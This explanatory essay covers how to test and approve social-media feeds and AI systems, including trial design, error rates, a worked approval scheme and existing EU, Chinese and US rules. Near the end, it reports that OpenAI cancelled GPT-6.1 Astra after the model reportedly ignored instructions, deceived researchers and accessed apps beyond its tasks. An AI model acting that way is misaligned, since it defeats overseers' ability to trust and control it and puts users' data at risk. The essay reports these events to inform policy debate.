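People's reactions change with time even if nothing else does. A new button gets clicks because it is new, while annoyance with too many adverts may take months to drive someone away. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities:

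| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest tested a badge feature | Daily users up 7% | Still up, but by only 2.5% |
| Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered and overtook the comparison group after three months |
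| Facebook removed quality checks, including one against clickbait, from some users' ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |

A two-week trial would have exaggerated the benefit of Pinterest's badges and shown the wrong direction of effect in the other three cases. Effects can also grow over time. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, published in 2025, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

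The experts nevertheless agreed that complete reversals are rare, and thought that published work overstates how common they are because they make good stories. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, staff would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft looked for significant results that had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

That is reassuring about the measures these companies track, such as visits and viewing time. It is much weaker evidence about users' beliefs or skills, which the companies rarely measure, and two months is still a short time. The record is also selective because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, teams usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so nobody learns how those effects would have developed.

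For political attitudes, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X is the best evidence that an effect can last after the novelty wears off. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a change, so they suspect they measured a settled effect. They expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing material. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that journalists and politicians might then write differently. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiment couldn't test it.

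### What longer and larger tests cost

A platform can keep a random group of users on an old version while updating it for everyone else. Moehring and colleagues propose year-long, audited experiments that would work this way. They want platforms to run the experiments continuously, publish the results and measure the total harm to groups at particular risk.

Engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users go without improvements, including safeguards like those that TikTok reportedly withheld from its control group. The results can also be hard to interpret. After a year, the two versions may differ by hundreds of updates, and a difference in well-being between the groups could come from any of them. The old version may also change, because it may keep learning from data that users of the new one produce. And its users still see posts that people wrote to do well under the new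 ranking, so the comparison misses most of the ranking's effect on what people post.

Researchers who have to recruit their own volunteers also lose many of them. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, but losing so many participants makes small effects harder to detect.

Cluster trials, which assign whole schools or towns, capture more of the influence that users have on each other, but they are less precise because people in the same place tend to resemble one another. Statisticians estimate the number of independent people that a sample is worth as:

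effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the number of pupils, m is the number in each school, and r is how alike schoolmates are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 40 schools of 500 pupils and an r of only 0.02, the 20,000 pupils give about as much information as 1,820 independently sampled pupils. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect rises from 0.04 to 0.13 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for the experiments on X.

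Leakage also remains a problem, because pupils have friends at other schools and many would ignore a request to stay off social media. A company mainly worried about shared training data can separate the two groups' data instead, but Brennan and colleagues found in simulations that this can introduce a new bias, because each algorithm has less data to learn from and the performance of one may fall more than that of the other.

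Retesting after major updates deals with a different problem, which is that the system people use may no longer be the one researchers tested. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, suggest an inexpensive way to see how much retraining matters. They trained three kinds of recommender on a year of book ratings, then relabelled half of the second year's books as new items to create a sudden change and retrained the systems on both years. They then checked how often each system's top 20 suggestions for a reader included a favourite book held back from the second year's data. Retraining raised that rate by 18 percentage points for one algorithm and about 28 for the other two. A regulator might reasonably want to retest the kinds that change more sooner than the others. But the method measures how accurate the recommendations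 are, so it can't replace a new trial on people.

A company also cannot run a long trial of every change. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

Statistical methods can help estimate long-term effects from short tests. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) combines data from groups of users who enter a test at different times to estimate how the effect of a change will develop. It also estimates the value lost when users leave, since a change can look good at first and neutral later while driving people away. Such forecasts need checking against at least a few long experiments. In the Pandora study, predictions from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

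### What a short trial can still catch

Defenders of short trials can reply that the worst failures tend to show up quickly. A company would not need six months to discover that a new ranking had tripled the amount of self-harm content in teenagers' feeds. One week was enough to show that the sleep reminders were keeping people up. In an experiment on X, moving hostile posts down the feed affected polarization after seven days, and the six-month study later found an effect in the same direction.

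This is a good argument for running short trials and for stopping a release when a trial reveals serious harm. A clean result after a week is a weaker argument for going ahead, because it can't rule out harms that accumulate or depend on other people's behaviour. A month after Facebook removed the quality checks, the affected users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, so anyone judging by those numbers would have thought clickbait was good for business.

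## How test results could decide approval

Suppose a six-month trial finds that a new feed raises hostility towards the other party by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07. A regulator can't tell from those numbers whether to allow the feed. The true effect may be zero, or it may be more than twice the estimate. To decide, the regulator needs rules that everyone knew before the trial began.

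### What the rules have to settle

The rules have to specify in advance which outcome will decide approval. If researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes of a harmless feed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly from the baseline at the 5% level. Without a prespecified outcome, a critic or the company could pick whichever result best supported their case.

They also have to set a fixed baseline. A company would probably prefer to compare each update with the version before it. If the limit is 0.05 s.d. and every update makes users 0.04 s.d. more hostile, ten updates in a row could pass and leave users 0.4 s.d. more hostile. A fixed baseline prevents this, but the company then has to keep an old version running.

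The threshold is the largest harm that the regulator will accept. Statistical significance can't replace it, because a trial with a million people in each group could reliably detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice.

A test needs a stopping rule because people are tempted to check the results early. If researchers test a harmless feed at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a difference looks significant, they will wrongly find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They can avoid most of this increase by planning one or two early checks and using a much stricter standard for them.

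Finally, some event has to trigger a new test. The Wired essay compares this with how the FDA regulates nutritional supplements less strictly than medicines. Because many small changes to a feed can add up to a new product, the trigger should depend on how much the current version differs from the approved one.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, the limit for a feed's effect on a measure of distress might be 0.10 s.d. If the regulator has to prove harm, it can block the feed only when the whole 95% interval for that effect lies above zero. If the company has to prove safety, the feed passes only when the whole interval lies below 0.10.

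The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong decision for two feeds. The harmful feed truly raises distress by 0.10 s.d., and the harmless feed has no effect on it.

| People per group | Regulator must prove harm: harmful feed passes | Regulator must prove harm: harmless feed fails | Company must prove safety: harmful feed passes | Company must prove safety: harmless feed fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
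| 250 | 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 4,000 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Moving the burden of proof swaps the two error rates, but only a larger trial is more accurate. A company with a doubtful product benefits from a small, imprecise trial when the regulator has to prove harm. If the company has to prove safety instead, the same trial would probably keep its product off the market, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one.

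Which mistake is worse depends on the product and on how common harmful updates are. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates resemble the harmful feed, the other 95 are harmless, and each trial has 1,000 people per group. If the regulator has to prove harm, about two harmful updates pass and about two harmless ones fail. If the company has to prove safety, almost no harmful updates pass, but 37 harmless ones fail.

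Before rounding, the shift stops 1.8 more harmful updates but also blocks 34.8 more harmless ones. The shift is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a harmful update does at least 19 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That seems likely for a change that might spread self-harm videos, but unlikely for a new way of sorting holiday photos. Blocking a harmless update also does less damage if the company can resubmit it with a larger trial.

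### The price of finding rare harms

A feed can leave average distress unchanged while driving a few people into a crisis. To find such a harm, researchers have to count cases. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people harmed with the baseline and p₂ the share harmed with the new system. The first factor comes from the earlier sample-size formula and again gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. Even with groups that large, researchers would expect only about 24 cases with the baseline and 47 with the new system.

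| Rise in the rate of harm | People per group |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| From 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| From 1 to 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |

On an app with 50 million users, a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would mean 50,000 more people harmed. The company could easily find 47,000 users for the trial, since that is less than 0.1% of its audience. Finding out which of them had been harmed would be expensive. If that took a $100 interview with each person, the interviews alone would cost $4.7 million. Counting cases from the app's own records would cost far less, but those records contain clicks and viewing times instead of diagnoses, so the trial would depend on a surrogate measure.

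A start-up with 20,000 users would have too few users to run this trial, however much it spent. An approval law would therefore have to require less of small services and more as they grow. This is reasonable because the same rate of harm affects fewer people on a small service.

### A worked example

The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator uses it. A company wants to replace the ranking on its video app, which has 50 million users, and must prove that the new ranking is safe. The main outcome is a questionnaire score for psychological distress, and the baseline is the current ranking. The stages roughly follow the order of Wired's proposal and of the phases that Park and colleagues set out for medical AI.

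| Stage | Test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Simulated users, some of them easily influenced, use each ranking for a simulated year | The new ranking moves users' estimated preferences no further than the old one does |
| 2. Artificial accounts | 300 accounts on each ranking watch 200 videos apiece | The top of the 95% interval for the ratio of harmful videos, new to old, is below 1.25 |
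| 3. Volunteers | 4,000 adults on each ranking complete a three-month trial | The top of the interval for the rise in distress is below 0.10 s.d. |
| 4. Staged release | 500,000 random users get the new ranking and 500,000 keep the old one | The top of the interval for the rise in crises is below 0.25 in 1,000 |
| 5. Monitoring | 1% of users keep the old ranking for a year | Both limits still hold after six and twelve months |

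The simulation is the weakest evidence, even if it has reproduced past experiments, so passing it should only allow testing to continue. A failure is more useful evidence. If the new ranking does well only by changing its simulated users, the developer should find out why before showing it to anyone.

In the second stage, some accounts pose as 13-year-olds and others as adults, and each follows a fixed routine. People check a sample of the labels. If 2% of videos are harmful under both rankings, and videos within one account's feed are slightly correlated (an intracluster correlation of 0.01), the new ranking has nearly a 90% chance of passing.

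With 4,000 people per group, a ranking that has no effect on distress would almost certainly pass the third stage. One that raised distress by exactly 0.10 standard deviations would pass 2.5% of the time. An independent board checks the results once, after six weeks, and ends the trial early only if the evidence of harm is overwhelming. Afterwards everyone returns to the old ranking for a month and answers the questionnaire again. An outside team should run this stage, because Park and colleagues recommend that developers not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

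The fourth stage looks for rarer harm. Suppose one user in 1,000 normally opens the app's link to a crisis helpline during the test period. With half a million people per group, the company could reliably detect a rise to about 1.18 in 1,000. A feed that made the link easier to find would also raise the count, so an investigator would have to look into any increase.

If the ranking passes, the company releases it region by region in random order and compares the regions that have it with those that don't have it yet. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Park and colleagues include it in their designs for late phases. For a feed, it could show some of the changes in what local creators post.

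During monitoring, users on the old ranking still get every new safety feature. If the live version starts ordering more than 10% of video pairs differently from the approved version, it goes back to the second stage. Approval covers only adults until the company has run a trial with teenagers whose parents have consented.

All this might take eight months before full release, so the scheme could cover only the few changes most likely to affect people.

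### The closest existing rules

No major jurisdiction had a scheme like this in December 2026. Several had parts of one.

| Rule | Evidence about effects on people | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | The developer need not run a trial, but an authority has to show actual or likely harm | Yes, if an authority shows a breach |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Optional, as one of several ways to assess risk | The developer's own criteria apply first; the European Commission can step in |
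| China's algorithm filing | A self-assessment, with no trial on users | No, because filing follows launch |
| China's rules for human-like AI | Usage figures, but no comparison with a baseline | Yes, if the assessment is missing or the risk is serious |
| US accord of September 2026 | None | No |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to systems with "the objective, or the effect" of such distortion, so a company can break it without meaning to.

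A randomized trial would be the best evidence that a system changed a person's decision, but the developer doesn't have to run one before release. The Act counts software that produces recommendations as AI, so the ban could apply to a feed. It's less clear whether ordering posts by predicted engagement counts as a manipulative technique.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a test before release. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the Act's duties for the most powerful models. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter has to assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation", which the code defines as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This definition fits a chatbot running a covert political campaign much better than one that makes students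 worse at algebra.

Companies that sign choose how to evaluate the risk. They can run experiments with people, as Google DeepMind did on manipulation, or use benchmarks and simulations. They promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. They report to the EU's AI Office but need not wait for its approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that companies restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine companies that refuse.

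China regulates feeds more directly. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies whose recommenders can influence public opinion must file details of the algorithm and a self-assessment with the authorities within ten working days of launching the service. The filing doesn't have to include a measurement of the algorithm's effect on users.

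In July 2026 China added rules for AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links the rules to concerns about emotional dependence and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. The rules prohibit inducing emotional dependence and using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again after significant technical changes and on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists before they list the app. The authorities can also suspend a service, which is a much heavier penalty than the fines of at most about $30,000.

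The assessment has to cover how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the company handles users in extreme situations. A service that has not launched has no usage to report, so only the later assessments can include these figures. The figures also lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether a companion made its users lonelier. China could fix this by requiring a randomized trial when a service reaches 100,000 monthly users.

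The rules exclude education services, work assistants and programs that answer factual questions, so they do not cover the kind of chatbot used in the trials on learning. Separate ethics rules from March 2026 may fill part of the gap. Latham & Watkins report that they require expert review of certain high-risk AI work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its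 developers intend. The named dangers include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

The accord does not mention users' preferences, reasoning or mental health. It covers models but not feeds, even though Google and Meta run some of the world's largest feeds. Its auditors will judge whether the controls work, so a company could get an excellent report without measuring how its chatbot affects users.

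Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

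US officials test some models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and five developers. The tests focus on what models can do and on national security.

### When a company blocks its own product

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

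This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to hold back a valuable product even when no law requires it to. It is weaker evidence that companies would do the same because of a product's effects on users. Researchers can observe deception in a test within hours, whereas a loss of independent reasoning might take months to appear. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold its assistant back, since customers don't want one that accesses their apps without permission, but a chatbot that makes people dependent may be very popular.

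Outsiders also can't check what standard OpenAI set, or whether it would have changed that standard for a more important launch. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that executives pushed for faster testing. The same company may apply its standards more strictly at some times than at others.

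OpenAI has accepted part of the argument for changing this. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

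In November OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). With similar access, psychologists and education researchers could run the trials on users that these assessments leave out.

### Objections to approval

A US law requiring approval for feeds would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as protected expression when it reflects the platform's own content standards. The majority did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak.

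Defenders of approval can reply that a limit on distress or lost sleep applies whatever the videos are about. This reply is much weaker for political attitudes. If an agency could block a feed for making users more conservative, or more hostile to the governing party, it could protect the government from its critics. China's rules for human-like AI put both kinds of control in one list, which bans inducing emotional dependency as well as content that spreads rumours or violates "socialist core values". A law that limited approval to health, sleep and learning would cover less than the original proposal, but it would be much safer.

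Consent is a problem at the fourth stage of the scheme. A company can ask 8,000 volunteers for permission, but if it studies only those who agree among the million users in the staged release, it will miss people who ignore requests to take part. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, without asking them. When researchers published the results in 2014, many people were outraged, and the journal's editor expressed concern that users had not been able to opt out.

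The usual reply is that companies routinely change feeds without consent, and a trial at least exposes fewer people and produces knowledge. This is persuasive when the company would otherwise have released the update to everyone, but it doesn't justify deliberately making a feed worse to see what happens. A reasonable compromise would be to notify users, let them opt out, and have an independent ethics board approve the plan. Friends and family of people in the trial still wouldn't have consented, but that is also true of every ordinary update.

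Companies may also design their products to pass the tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and a feed could similarly behave better towards accounts that look artificial. Regulators can make this harder by keeping their test accounts secret. Measuring real people's distress or exam marks also helps, because a company can't easily improve those without improving the product.

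But a company can still focus on the named outcome and neglect the others. If the rule limits distress, a ranking might pass by filling the feed with soothing videos that keep people up late. Announcing the main outcome in advance and choosing some others at random would reduce this problem. Results on the randomly chosen outcomes could lead to further investigation without automatically blocking the product.

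Waiting for approval delays the benefits of harmless systems. For example, an update that would reduce self-harm videos helps nobody until it is approved. The obvious solution is a fast route for safety fixes, though an agency would have to check that they really are safety fixes.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a proposed US framework that would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release. The agency could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish by a deadline. The institute warns that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. The deadline puts the burden on the regulator, because developers can release a model even if its test is unfinished. If they had to wait for the test to finish, an underfunded agency could hold up the whole industry.

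The hardest choice is where to set the threshold, because no experiment can determine how much harm is acceptable. A ranking exactly at the limit in the fourth stage would lead to 12,500 more crises among the app's 50 million users. Some people would find that intolerable, while others would point to the pleasure and useful information that the other users get from the app.

Under the EU's code, and in OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company set the limit. An agency would have less reason to favour the product, but its officials might be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful feed they approved than for a good one they blocked. A legislature could set the limit and let the agency decide how to measure whether a product meets it, but legislators would then have to tell voters how many extra crises they would accept.
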